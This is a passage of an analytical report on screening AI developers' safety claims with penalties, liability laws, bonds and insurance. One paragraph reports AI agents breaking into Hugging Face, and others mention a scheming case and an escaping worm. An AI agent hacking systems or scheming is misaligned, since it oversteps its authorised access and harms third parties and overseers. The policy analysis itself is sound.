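A developer that releases a dangerous system earns money every year that the system causes no harm, and during those years its record looks as good as a careful company's. Whether the developer knew of the danger makes little difference to anyone the system later harms. Foster and Young make the same point about investors, who lose their money whether the manager is a con artist or wrongly believes he has skill.

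But Oz can sell almost any gamble on the market at a fair price, so he can choose which record to fake and know his exact chance of success. A developer that doesn't understand its system can take more risk by leaving out safeguards, but it won't know how much more.

The result on penalties applies even less well to AI developers. It depends on the skilled manager having a better use for the escrowed money because she is good at investing, but knowing how an AI system fails doesn't help a company earn more on a deposit. In the licence example, the competent assessor and the bluffer responded differently to a $5 billion penalty because they expected to pay different amounts, and the hedge fund argument doesn't change that.

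Regulators can also observe more about an AI system than how long it has gone without a disaster. Attempted attacks and disabled filters are more common than catastrophes and may come to light much sooner. Foster and Young's impossibility result applies to investors who, like Oz's, judge by returns alone, so it does not directly cover a regulator that collected such evidence or inspected the developer's methods.

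### A penalty for failing too late

Olszewski and Sandroni used one penalty contract, the simple refutation contract, to separate informed from uninformed experts when the wait is unlimited. In their example, one swan appears in each period. The same contract could apply to a system that either has a disaster in a given year or doesn't.

The developer states a theory, which gives the probability of a disaster in each future year, and immediately receives a payment of 0.1. The regulator uses the theory to choose a cut-off year such that, if the theory is right, there is at most a 5% chance that the first disaster comes later. If the first disaster comes after the cut-off, the developer pays a penalty of 1. The developer pays nothing if the first disaster comes earlier or never comes.

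For example, a system with a 10% risk of disaster each year has a 4.7% chance of getting through 29 years without one, so a developer that states this risk gets a cut-off of year 29. A developer that states a 50% yearly risk gets a cut-off of year 5. A developer that says its system can never fail pays for any disaster, whenever it happens.

The contract tests only whether the developer knows the odds of a disaster, not whether those odds are acceptable. The developer that stated 10% therefore pays nothing if a disaster happens in the first year, although this looks perverse.

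A competent assessor that states the true probabilities has at most a 5% chance of paying the penalty. It expects to gain at least 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05, so it signs. This is true at any level of risk, because a suitable cut-off always exists. The probabilities that the first disaster falls in year 1, year 2 and so on add up to at most 100%, so by choosing a late enough cut-off, the regulator can make the probability that the first disaster comes after it as small as it likes.

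An uninformed developer that uses worst-case evaluation could try the method that worked with the ten types of failure and choose its theory at random. Olszewski and Sandroni's proof that this fails is short:

1. Each theory the developer might draw has a cut-off in some definite year. For any lottery over theories, there is therefore a year M such that the lottery produces a cut-off of M or earlier at least 90% of the time.
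2. One of the possible futures is that the system runs perfectly until year M and has its first disaster the year after.
3. In that future, the developer pays the penalty with a probability of at least 90%. Its average result is at best 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, which is worse than declining.

The developer could change the lottery to favour theories with later cut-offs, but then M would be later too. The minimax theorem, which protects the uninformed expert in *Contracts and uncertainty*, doesn't apply here because it rules out the kind of jump these payoffs have. The developer pays the same penalty whether the first disaster comes in year 30 or year one million, but pays nothing if no disaster ever comes.

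The developer that declines this offer is unusual in having no view about when its system might fail and assuming the worst. A bluffer with any settled beliefs can state them as its theory. The regulator then sets the cut-off so that the bluffer believes it has at most a 5% chance of paying. The bluffer therefore signs for the same reason as the competent assessor.

Suppose the bluffer thinks its annual risk of disaster is equally likely to be 1% or 10%. Its cut-off is year 230, because it puts the chance of the system getting that far without a disaster at just under 5%. Whether these beliefs have any basis doesn't affect its decision, so sincerely mistaken developers sign as well.

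In *A nonmanipulable test* (2009), Olszewski and Sandroni acknowledge that a less pessimistic uninformed expert may accept this kind of contract. They also see a weakness in the simple version, which catches a random theory only when the first disaster comes very late, and they have constructed a more complicated test that catches one in many more possible futures.

### What discounting does to the contract

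The simple refutation contract assumes that a developer minds a penalty in 300 years as much as one tomorrow. The safer a developer claims its system is, the later its penalty can come. A developer that states a risk of 1% a year can't owe anything for 299 years. One that states 1 in 1,000 can't owe anything for almost 3,000 years, the figure the rule of three gave for the same risk.

Suppose instead that the developer's discount factor is 0.8 a year. A penalty of 1 due in 11 years is worth only 0.8^11 = 0.086 today, which is less than the payment of 0.1. The developer therefore profits from any theory whose penalty can't fall due for 11 years, even if the developer is certain to pay the penalty eventually. Stating a risk of 20% a year is enough, because the cut-off is then year 14, and the developer can do this without a lottery or any knowledge of its system.

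At a discount factor of 0.95, the penalty has to be at least 45 years away (0.95^45 = 0.099). A developer who states a risk of 5% a year meets this condition, because the cut-off is then year 59.

A larger penalty postpones the safe date but doesn't eliminate it. With a yearly discount factor of 0.8, making the penalty a thousand times as large means the bluffer needs a theory that protects it for 42 years instead of 11. Discounting also removes the jump that kept the minimax theorem from applying, because the penalty for a disaster in year one million is now almost the same as no penalty. This is why Olszewski and Sandroni could prove that no contract with limited payments separates the two experts once both discount the future.

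A penalty that grew with interest would cancel the effect of discounting. But at a discount factor of 0.8 it would have to grow by 25% a year, so a $1 billion penalty would become $9.3 billion after ten years and about $7.5 trillion after forty.

Discounting does less harm to an ordinary licence, where the wait for a penalty is finite. In the $100 million example, suppose the competent assessor's claim has a 1% total chance of failing and the bluffer's has a 10% chance, but the regulator needs five years to discover a failure and collect the money. At a discount factor of 0.8, each dollar of penalty is worth 33 cents to the developer at signing. The range of penalties that separates the two rises from $1–10 billion to about $3.05–30.5 billion. The top of the range is still ten times the bottom, so the regulator can offset the delay by demanding about three times as much, provided the developers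 could pay it.

That works only if they are equally patient. The bluffer might be a start-up short of cash, with a discount factor of 0.8, while the competent assessor is an established company with a factor of 0.95. If the penalty comes after five years, any amount between $3.05 billion and $12.9 billion turns away the bluffer and keeps the competent assessor. If it comes after 14 years, the bluffer will sign at any penalty up to $22.7 billion, while the competent assessor drops out above $20.5 billion. No penalty can then separate them, even though the bluffer thinks its own risk is ten times as high.

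### The best time to stop waiting

If waiting improves the evidence but weakens the threat, there ought to be a best time to stop waiting. *Only Time Will Tell* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2021) works out that time for a related problem. An employer hires someone who secretly chooses between working carefully, which takes more effort, and working carelessly. The results emerge only gradually. The employee can't pay a penalty, so the employer can only postpone a reward and withhold it if something goes wrong. Postponing is costly because the employee is more impatient than the employer and wants a larger reward for waiting.

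For failures that are rarer when the employee is careful, Hoffmann and colleagues measure the evidence in a clean record of length t as

I(t) = 1 − (chance of a clean record if careless) / (chance of a clean record if careful)

I(t), which measures how informative the evidence is after t years, starts at 0 and never falls, because the employer can always ignore new information. If the job pays better than anything else the employee could do, the best date for the reward is the one that maximises I(t) multiplied by a discount factor for t years, which reflects how much more impatient the employee is than the employer. The employer should therefore keep waiting as long as I(t) grows faster, in percentage terms, than the discount factor falls.

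With yearly failure risks of 1% for the careful and 10% for the careless, this formula gives a best wait of 4 years at a discount factor of 0.8 and 11 years at 0.95. If both risks are ten times smaller, at 0.1% and 1%, the best wait is still 4 years at 0.8 and rises only to 18 years at 0.95. Evidence from rare failures builds up slowly and almost steadily, so after a few years each additional year strengthens the evidence by a smaller proportion than discounting weakens the penalty. For very rare disasters, the best wait therefore depends almost entirely on the discount factor, and the evidence is still poor when it ends. After 18 years at the lower risks, a careless employee is only 15% less likely than a careful one to have a clean record.

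This model describes deterrence rather than screening, since anyone in it can choose to be careful. A regulator screening developers would also find that a longer wait provides more evidence but leads impatient developers to give the penalty less weight. However, it couldn't take its waiting period directly from the formula.

The wait should be shorter if the employee has good offers elsewhere. The employer must then pay well anyway, and a larger reward needs less evidence to support it. Sometimes the best contract pays on two dates, early to make the job attractive and late to use evidence that arrives later.

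Evidence may well arrive in bursts. Hoffmann and colleagues note that only a crisis really tests a bank's risk management. An AI developer's safeguards against skilled attackers may likewise go untested for years. In the model, the employer learns nothing while careful and careless employees are equally likely to fail, so a clean record from such a time is no reason for confidence.

Governments have already imposed waits of this kind on bankers. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, regulators blamed bonuses based on short-term results for encouraging excessive risks. *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (2021) reports that, by 2021, British rules required banks to defer bonuses for three to seven years and allowed bonuses to be taken back for seven to ten years in cases of severe underperformance. At Barclays alone, the rules covered 1,746 employees.

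The economists doubt that rules deferring bankers' bonuses reliably reduce risk, because shareholders decide what bankers' contracts reward. Shareholders who expect the government to rescue a failing bank may want its staff to take large risks. If a regulator makes them defer bonuses, they can respond by changing the size of the bonus or the fixed salary. The rule discourages risk-taking only if it makes it more expensive for shareholders to reward risky behaviour than careful behaviour.

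In Hoffmann and colleagues' model, requiring moderate deferral of bankers' pay reliably increases their effort to manage risk when they have lucrative alternatives. Otherwise the effect depends on how information arrives over time. Stringent deferral requirements "unambiguously backfire". Hoffmann and colleagues prefer making shareholders put up more of their own capital, so that the people who write the contracts have more to lose.

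An AI company's owners could respond in the same way. If a rule deferred its executives' bonuses for ten years, the owners would be just as eager to release a product early, and they could raise the executives' salaries to make up for the delay. A penalty on the company affects the owners directly, but the executives who sign the safety claim may not expect to still work there when the penalty falls due.

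### When the signatories expect to be gone

Suppose an executive has a discount factor of 0.95 and a 20% chance of leaving the company each year, and stops caring about the penalty once she has left. Her effective discount factor is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. She therefore weighs a penalty five years away at only 25% of its face value, compared with 77% if she were certain to stay. If she believes her company's claim has a 10% chance of failing, the penalty must be $3.9 billion, rather than $1.3 billion, to stop her from signing for a licence worth $100 million. A clawback that still applied after she left would make up some of the difference, though her bonus is likely to be tiny compared with the company's penalty.

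Staff turnover can also change what the company knows. If the engineers who understood the system leave in the second year of a five-year claim, the company is still liable for a claim that nobody there can defend. It could assess the system competently when it signed, but it may be unable to recognise warning signs later.

A belief that AI will soon transform the world affects the decision in much the same way as an expected departure. A developer with a discount factor of 0.95 might also see a 15% chance each year of changes so large that a fine agreed today would no longer matter or no regulator could collect it. Its effective discount factor is then about 0.81. In the refutation contract, a bluff becomes safe once the penalty is 11 years away, rather than 45.

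The same belief may raise the value of the licence. To use invented figures, a company that thinks whoever leads over the next two years will dominate the market could value an early licence at $1 billion instead of $100 million. If it also thinks its claim has a 10% chance of failing, the penalty needed to deter it rises from $1 billion to $10 billion before any discounting. A delayed penalty may therefore have the least effect on the developers who expect the most from their technology.

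Rapid change also shortens each system's record. DeepMind set a four-month limit for its scheming case. Over four months, a system with a 1% annual risk has a 99.7% chance of a clean record, and a system with a 10% annual risk has a 96.5% chance, so a clean record favours the safer system by only 1.03 to 1. A company that replaces its model every four months for five years will have 15 short records. A regulator can learn something about the company from these records if its methods stay the same, but very little about the newest model.

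Heavy use reveals common failures sooner, as it did with OpenAI's GPT-4o update, so penalties for those failures need only a short waiting period. But a disaster with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 will almost certainly not happen before the developer replaces the system. A penalty for a safety claim about such a disaster therefore needs to be triggered by an earlier event, such as a safeguard being disabled.

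## What can be collected: fines, lawsuits, bonds and insurance

Even a penalty that falls due quickly won't deter a developer that doubts anyone will collect it. In the signing rule so far, every failure leads to full payment. In practice, a failure may go unnoticed or be impossible to trace to the developer's system, or the developer may not have the money to pay.

Two more numbers bring these problems into the rule. Call the chance that somebody detects the failure and attributes it to the developer q, and the most that anyone can then collect A. As before, u is the gain from signing, p is the probability of failure as the developer sees it, and d is the penalty. If the penalty arrives after t years and δ is the yearly discount factor, a risk-neutral developer signs if

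u ≥ p × q × min(d, A) × δ^t

where min(d, A) means the smaller of the two amounts.

In the $100 million licence example, an immediate $5 billion penalty kept out the bluffer that put its risk at 10%. Suppose the regulator can collect at most $2 billion, and only after five years. At an annual discount factor of 0.8, that penalty is worth about $655 million today. A 10% chance of losing it has an expected cost of about $66 million, which is less than $100 million, so the bluffer signs even if it is sure that investigators would trace any failure to its system. So does any other developer that puts its risk below about 15%. Raising the contractual penalty to $50 billion would not change this, because the regulator could still collect only $2 billion.

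The expected cost is even lower when a failure is hard to trace. If investigators have a 50% chance of tracing it, the bluffer expects to lose only $33 million. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, give the example of an attacker who uses an AI tool to find a software flaw and write malware that exploits it. The victim and its insurer may never learn that AI was involved, whereas a car crash is much harder to hide.

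Investigators may also be least likely to trace failures to the developers that a regulator most wants to deter. Suppose a competent assessor with a 1% risk keeps such good records that investigators would trace 90% of its failures, while the bluffer with a 10% risk keeps so few that they would trace 9%. Both then face a 0.9% chance of paying, so no penalty can separate them. Requiring developers to keep logs, and punishing missing ones, therefore helps with screening as well as investigation.

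### The judgment-proof problem

Lawyers call someone judgment-proof if they can't pay what a court orders them to pay. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell concluded that people who know this in advance take too little care, engage in risky activities too often, and have little reason to buy liability insurance, since much of it would cover damages they could never have paid themselves.

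A developer with $2 billion in assets might consider two safeguards that cost $50 million each. The first would prevent a 5% chance of a $2 billion accident, saving the developer $100 million on average. The second would prevent a 1% chance of a $500 billion disaster, saving the world $5 billion on average. But the developer can lose only the $2 billion it has, so the second safeguard would save it just $20 million on average. That is less than the safeguard costs, so the developer buys only the first.

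Nobody can collect a penalty after a large enough catastrophe, because the courts may have stopped working or money may no longer matter. Suppose the bluffer's 10% risk consists of a 9% chance of a failure that courts could deal with and a 1% chance of a catastrophe on this scale. The penalty then affects its decision only through the 9%. A developer that thinks such a catastrophe is the only possible failure expects to pay no penalty. Its managers may want very much to avoid a disaster that could kill them too, but they would want that without any contract.

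One answer is to collect after a smaller accident, while the developer can still pay. The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts award punitive damages (payments beyond the victim's loss) against AI developers whose smaller accidents suggest that they risked a much larger, uninsurable one. A court would have to establish how close the smaller accident came to being a catastrophe, which could be very hard.

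People disagree about whether the largest AI developers are judgment-proof. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024, so a $2 billion penalty would equal about a week's profit. But the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a policy brief from a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, warns that a single failure could do more damage than any victim or insurer can absorb. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung's *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) argues more narrowly that lawsuits can't give a company a financial reason to avoid harms larger than everything it owns.

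Part of the disagreement arises because people have different disasters and companies in mind. Alphabet could pay for an accident that cost $1 billion, but not for one that killed 100,000 people, which would cost $1 trillion at a round $10 million per life. A company with $500 million in annual revenue would need four years' revenue to pay even $2 billion.

A company's market value is also a poor guide to what it could pay. Much of an AI developer's value comes from expected future profits, and a disaster could wipe out that value before any victim got to court. A large company can also place its riskiest system in a subsidiary that owns very little, since courts usually don't make a parent company pay its subsidiary's debts.

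Trout adds that the prospect of a government rescue caps a company's losses much as bankruptcy does. Besides developers' inability to pay full damages, he bases his case for insurance on a race for market share, overconfidence, and too little spending on safety research whose benefits would go partly to competitors. Any of these could make a developer careless even if it had plenty of money.

### False statements, broken promises and harm

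A law can make a developer pay for saying something false, for breaking a rule, or for the harm its system causes. Only the last resembles a penalty for a failed safety claim, and American state laws on advanced AI mostly rely on the other two.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) forbids developers of the most capable models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a kind the bill lists, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances.

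The exemption separates developers who knowingly bluff from at least some who are sincerely mistaken. A developer can't plead good faith if its own emails show that it doubted the claim. It also has to show that its belief was reasonable, which gives sincere developers some reason to check. But the state's attorney general has to prove the case after the fact, and a single disaster can't refute a stated probability.

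The penalty is small in any case. A large developer owes at most $1 million per violation under the enforcement clause, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. The clause penalizes making a false statement, failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident, and not following the developer's own published safety framework, but it does not penalize causing a disaster. It applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which earn $1 million in less than a day. A developer with a $100 million licence at stake would sign a claim it knew to be false, even if it were certain to pay the maximum.

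New York's RAISE Act copies most of this. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, caps fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The original limits were $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Even the original limit for a first violation was a tenth of the licence's value. Victims cannot sue under the act, and a large developer can argue that somebody else was responsible for the harm. The governor signed the amendments in March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also enacted a law centred on transparency, safety frameworks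 and incident reporting.

California's SB 53 did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. State senator Scott Wiener, the law's sponsor, considers the narrower law a mistake. OpenAI then asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. The state is still investigating, and its attorney general subpoenaed the company in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

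California may soon have a penalty that doesn't depend on a company's cash. In November 2026 the state recommended mandatory safety standards, independent testing and the power to order an immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These proposals are not yet law. A shutdown takes away a developer's future income, which may be worth far more than its cash. The developer still can't lose more than the business is worth, and a company about to run out of money has little future income to lose.

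The European Union's AI Act allows much larger fines. The European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is €1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of €50 billion, but it may be only €15 million for a start-up. The act's timetable gave the Commission this power from 2 August 2026. The Commission must find that the provider intentionally or negligently broke its obligations under the act, for example by supplying misleading information or by failing to assess and reduce the most serious risks. As in California, a failed safety claim isn't enough by itself.

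A developer may owe more for a false safety claim under American securities law than under SB 53, if investors relied on the claim. Rule 10b-5 covers materially false or misleading statements that a company knowingly or recklessly makes to investors. Damages in private lawsuits under the rule have no fixed maximum and depend on what investors lost, so a developer whose shares fell by $10 billion after a disaster might owe billions.

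However, people injured by a disaster can't bring these lawsuits unless they also bought or sold shares. Sincerely mistaken developers are also hard to sue successfully, because a mistake made without recklessness is not fraud. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about documents for a public share offering, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong, although it can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about its basis. Listed developers can also get some protection for their forecasts by including meaningful warnings. Lawsuits under Rule 10b-5 must begin within five years of the violation, which may be too soon for a rare disaster.

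### Suing for the harm itself

Tort law lets people sue someone who has injured them or damaged their property. In most cases the victim must show that the defendant was negligent, meaning it failed to take reasonable care. Van der Merwe and colleagues think these rules already apply to AI developers. In one of their examples, a company asks its model to write a computer worm as a test. The worm escapes through a flaw in the company's containment and damages millions of machines. The company may be liable if reasonable precautions would have stopped the worm.

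Negligence liability could help with screening because the penalty depends on what the developer did as well as on what happened. A competent assessor can show a court its analysis, while a bluffer has little to show. Suppose a court would hold the bluffer liable for 80% of its failures and the competent assessor for 20%. If the licence is worth $100 million and the risk of failure is 10% for the bluffer and 1% for the competent assessor, any penalty between $1.25 billion and $50 billion would deter only the bluffer, provided it is paid immediately. The top of that range is 40 times the bottom, compared with ten times if developers pay after every failure. Negligence liability doesn't deter a sincerely mistaken developer, which expects to avoid the disaster and to win in court if one happens.

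It also relies on judges and juries seeing a difference that the regulator couldn't. They have some advantages, since they can demand internal documents, question engineers under oath, and study an actual failure. But developers could respond by producing documents that look good in court, much as the Nimrod safety case looked thorough before the aircraft caught fire.

Van der Merwe and colleagues note that lawsuits often take several years from filing to final judgment, and can take decades. If the bluffer expects to pay $2 billion after ten years, its expected cost at a discount factor of 0.8 falls from $66 million to about $21 million. Victims must also prove that the developer's actions caused their injury through the model's behaviour, often with other companies and users in between. Judges sometimes limit a company's liability for very large harms because they consider an enormous bill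 unfair.

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute published a model bill that would make developers of the most capable models strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so victims would not have to prove negligence or a defect. The harm would have to include at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure, from one event or over any 12 months. The bill would have no legal force until a legislature enacted it.

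The institute's summary of the bill gives no maximum for damages, so in practice a developer could owe everything it has. All the developers that contributed to a model would be jointly and severally liable, so a victim could collect the whole amount from any of them that had the money. That developer could then recover the others' shares. Victims would therefore be less likely to go uncompensated because the responsible company was bankrupt. However, a competent assessor that built on another company's model could also have to pay for that company's mistakes, which it might have no way to assess.

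Strict liability makes payment more likely after a failure, but victims would still have to show that the developer's model caused the harm. The developer would also owe nothing under the bill for an accident that killed 99 people and caused none of the other kinds of damage it lists, although it could still face an ordinary negligence suit.

| Rule and status in late 2026 | What the developer pays for | Maximum | What it would take to reach 100 million |
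|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force | False statements, missing reports, breaking its own framework | $1 million per violation | 100 violations |
| RAISE Act, amended version takes effect January 2027 | Much the same | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | 34 violations |
| EU AI Act, fines possible since August 2026 | Breaching duties, misleading the Commission | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Turnover of about €3.3 billion |
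| Rule 10b-5, in force | Misleading investors knowingly or recklessly | Investors' losses | A large enough fall in the share price |
| Tort law, in force | Harm, usually through negligence | No general limit | One large judgment or settlement |
| Strict liability bill, a proposal | Catastrophic harm | None stated | A single covered disaster could be enough |

### A bond paid in advance

A regulator can guard against a developer's bankruptcy by collecting the money in advance. A safety bond is a deposit that the developer forfeits if a trigger event occurs and otherwise gets back. The regulator then doesn't need to find the developer's assets or worry that its managers have spent or moved them. It still has to establish that the trigger event happened, and it can't take more than the deposit.

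Suppose the regulator wants a $2 billion bond for five years. A developer with an annual discount factor of 0.8 needs a return of 25% a year to be willing to wait for its money. If the account pays that rate, the deposit grows to $6.1 billion, which is worth $2 billion to the developer today, so posting the bond costs it nothing unless it forfeits the money. The licence is worth $100 million. The bluffer expects to lose $200 million and declines, while the competent assessor expects to lose $20 million and posts the bond.

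An ordinary savings account pays far less than 25%. At 5% a year, the deposit grows to only $2.55 billion, which is worth about $836 million to the developer today. Locking up the money costs the developer about $1.16 billion, even if it is certain to get the deposit back. The risk of forfeiting it adds only $8 million to that cost for the competent assessor and $84 million for the bluffer. Neither would pay that much for a $100 million licence, so the bond excludes both.

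A smaller bond doesn't help much. The competent assessor will post up to about $171 million and the bluffer up to about $160 million, so only a bond between those amounts separates them. The range is narrow because both developers face the same cost of locking up capital, and that cost is so large that the difference in their risks has little effect on how much each will post. A regulator would be unlikely to find the range without knowing both companies' finances. With an account that paid 25%, any bond between $1 billion and $10 billion would have separated them.

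If the regulator paid the higher rate itself but could earn only 5% on the deposit, it would need another $3.55 billion for every developer that got its bond back. Taxpayers would have to provide that money, which is more than the developer deposited.

Established companies can afford a bond more easily than start-ups. A company with a discount factor of 0.95 accepts a return of about 5.3% a year, so locking up $2 billion in an account that pays 5% costs it only $25 million. It will post the bond if it thinks its risk is below about 3.8%. A start-up with a discount factor of 0.8 won't post it even if it knows its system can't fail. The bond then screens companies by their access to cheap capital, and a small developer that understands its system may lose its market to a large one that doesn't.

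Matsushima's *Incentives in Hedge Funds* (2010) offers a solution to the similar problem that Foster and Young identified for hedge fund managers who place money in escrow. A capital gains tax reduces what a skilled manager gives up by locking away her own money, because she would have paid tax on its earnings. With a suitable fee and tax rate, only the skilled manager takes the job. Matsushima also considers managers who invest their own money alongside their clients'. That money still earns returns, and an unskilled manager is reluctant to gamble with it.

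A rough equivalent for an AI company would be a bond made of its own shares. The owners would lose no return while the shares sat in the account, since the shares would rise with the company. But the shares would probably have fallen by the time the regulator took them. If a disaster cut the share price by 90%, a bond worth $2 billion at signing would be worth only $200 million.

### Oil producers in Texas

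In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (working paper 2014, *American Economic Review* 2019), the economist Judson Boomhower studied what happened when Texas required oil and gas producers to post bonds. An oil well has to be plugged at the end of its life, or it can leak into groundwater. Small producers could often avoid the cost of plugging by going bankrupt and leaving the wells to the state.

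In the early 2000s Texas began to require financial security from every producer. A bond covering all of a company's wells ranged from $25,000 for up to ten wells to $250,000 for 100 or more. Instead of depositing the full amount, firms could buy a guarantee from a surety, a company that promises to pay if its customer doesn't. Each producer had to comply at its next annual licence renewal. Renewal dates were spread throughout the year and were unrelated to how safely a firm drilled, so Boomhower could compare similar firms that came under the rule at different times.

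According to the working paper, the rule pushed about 6% of producers out of the market immediately. Most of them were small, and they were more likely than others to have poor environmental records. Among the firms that stayed, the smallest 80% cut their oil production by about 4% on average. The largest 20%, which produced most of the oil, did not change their output. Environmental outcomes, including those related to groundwater contamination, improved sharply.

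The Texas case is good evidence that a bond can drive away some of the worst operators without wrecking an industry, though the $2 billion example might suggest otherwise. The Texas bonds were cheap by comparison. A firm that could buy a guarantee for a yearly fee didn't have to lock up its capital, and a firm with weak finances or a bad record would usually have had more trouble finding a surety.

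The study doesn't show that bonds sort firms by how well they understand their risks. An oil producer may have a poor record because it knowingly cuts corners. Some of the improvement may also have come from the remaining firms taking more care, which is deterrence rather than screening. Sureties could learn from thousands of earlier wells, and the cost of plugging a well is fairly predictable, but nobody has comparable records for AI catastrophes. The firms that left were more likely to have poor records, but some presumably had good ones and couldn't afford the bond.

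### Letting an insurer decide

When a developer must buy insurance, the price depends on the insurer's estimate of the risk rather than the developer's. Suppose the regulator requires a policy that pays $2 billion after five years if the developer's safety claim has failed. An insurer that earns 5% a year on the premium and prices the policy to break even would charge about $15.7 million today for a 1% risk and about $157 million for a 10% risk. If the licence is worth $100 million, the policy is worth buying for a competent assessor with a 1% risk but not for a bluffer with a 10% risk.

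A sincerely mistaken developer can't afford the insurance either. In the earlier example, this developer put its risk at 0.5% when the truth was 10%, and no penalty could deter it without also deterring the competent assessor. Now the insurer quotes it $157 million. The developer may think the quote is far too high, but its own estimate of the risk no longer determines what it pays.

This works only if the insurer knows each applicant's risk. Otherwise, the regulator has only passed its original problem to the insurer. If half the applicants have a 1% risk and half have a 10% risk, and the insurer can't tell which is which, it has to charge everyone about $86 million. Both types buy the policy, so it screens out nobody, and the competent assessor pays more than five times what its 1% risk would justify. If four in five applicants have a 10% risk, the price rises to about $128 million and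 both types drop out.

Developers will rarely buy this insurance voluntarily if they expect bankruptcy to protect them. Shavell argued in a 2005 paper on remedies for the judgment-proof problem that compulsory insurance works well if insurers can observe how careful their customers are and set premiums accordingly. If they can't, compulsory insurance may make customers less careful, because people who might have lost their own assets now lose only the premium. Requiring everyone to hold a minimum amount of assets can instead keep out poorer parties whose activities are worth the risk.

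Trout lists several ways insurers can keep their customers careful, including inspections, safety conditions, refusing cover, and deductibles, which leave the first part of any loss with the customer. A developer with a $200 million deductible still has some reason to avoid a failure.

A surety resembles an insurer, but after paying the regulator it tries to recover the money from the developer. It therefore screens mainly for failures that would bankrupt the developer. It might guarantee a $2 billion bond cheaply for a very rich company with a 10% risk of failure, because it expects the company to repay it, but refuse a start-up with a 1% risk. If the rich company knows its risk is 10%, it still expects to lose $200 million, which deters it from bluffing. If it sincerely underestimates the risk, however, the surety has little reason to correct it.

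### What an insurer would need to know

Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers can price most of the serious risks from AI, because insurers had so much trouble pricing the risk of cyberattacks. Companies didn't have to report most attacks, so insurers lacked data on how often they happened and what they cost. Attackers also kept changing their methods. Insurers failed to anticipate a surge of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 and then doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

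Cyber insurers also struggled to tell careful customers from careless ones. They relied mostly on questionnaires, which often didn't show whether a company had set up its safeguards properly. They based most premiums on revenue or industry, so a company that improved its security often paid no less than before. Insurers that wanted to inspect more thoroughly risked losing customers to competitors that asked fewer questions. After an attack, the lawyers managing the investigation sometimes didn't want anyone to record which safeguards had been in place, in case the record came up in court.

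An AI insurer would need to know how likely a system is to fail, which safeguards make failure less likely, and whether one flaw could cause losses for many customers at once. Insurers usually combine many separate risks, so that premiums from customers who have no accident pay the claims of those who do. If a hundred companies use the same AI model, a single fault could cause a hundred claims in one week. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that insurers would mostly help AI companies limit their liability, and they prefer laws that require companies to report incidents. They expect fewer problems with insuring risks such as self-driving car crashes, which are visible and frequent enough to provide good data.

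Competition between insurers can also bring back the winner's curse. Suppose five insurers examine a system with a true risk of 5% and estimate the risk at 1%, 3%, 5%, 7% and 9%. The fair price for $2 billion of cover is about $78 million, but the insurer with the lowest estimate offers it for $15.7 million and gets the customer. A mistaken developer can therefore look for an insurer that underestimates the risk instead of relying on its own optimism.

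Trout's proposal would avoid this problem. He wants a single specialised insurer to cover the few largest developers, and only for catastrophes. Ideally it would be a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, so each developer would help pay for the others' disasters and have a reason to care how they managed their risks. Trout would also forbid pure captives, insurers that a company sets up to insure only itself. A developer with its own captive would set its own premium, which would again depend on its own belief about the risk.

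A single insurer can still misjudge risk, and no competitor would correct it. If it overestimates the risk of an unusual but safe system, the developer cannot get coverage elsewhere. An insurer owned by the largest developers might also be slow to offer fair terms to a new rival.

### Selling the risk to investors

Catastrophe bonds transfer the risk of a disaster to investors. Insurers have long used them for hurricanes and earthquakes, and AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes a version for AI. Investors put money into a separate legal entity, which keeps it in safe assets. The developer pays the investors a yearly fee, called a coupon. If a defined disaster occurs, the entity pays out some or all of the money, and the investors lose that amount. Otherwise they get their money back when the bond ends. The money is set aside from the start, so victims don't have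 to rely on the developer or an insurer staying solvent.

The proposal assumes investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and, because nobody knows the true risk, would want a return several times as high. This produces a coupon of 10% to 14%. If five large developers each paid about $10 million a year, they could support a fund of $350 million to $500 million. That is less than the $1 billion of property damage where California's definition of catastrophic risk begins. The proposal suggests the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

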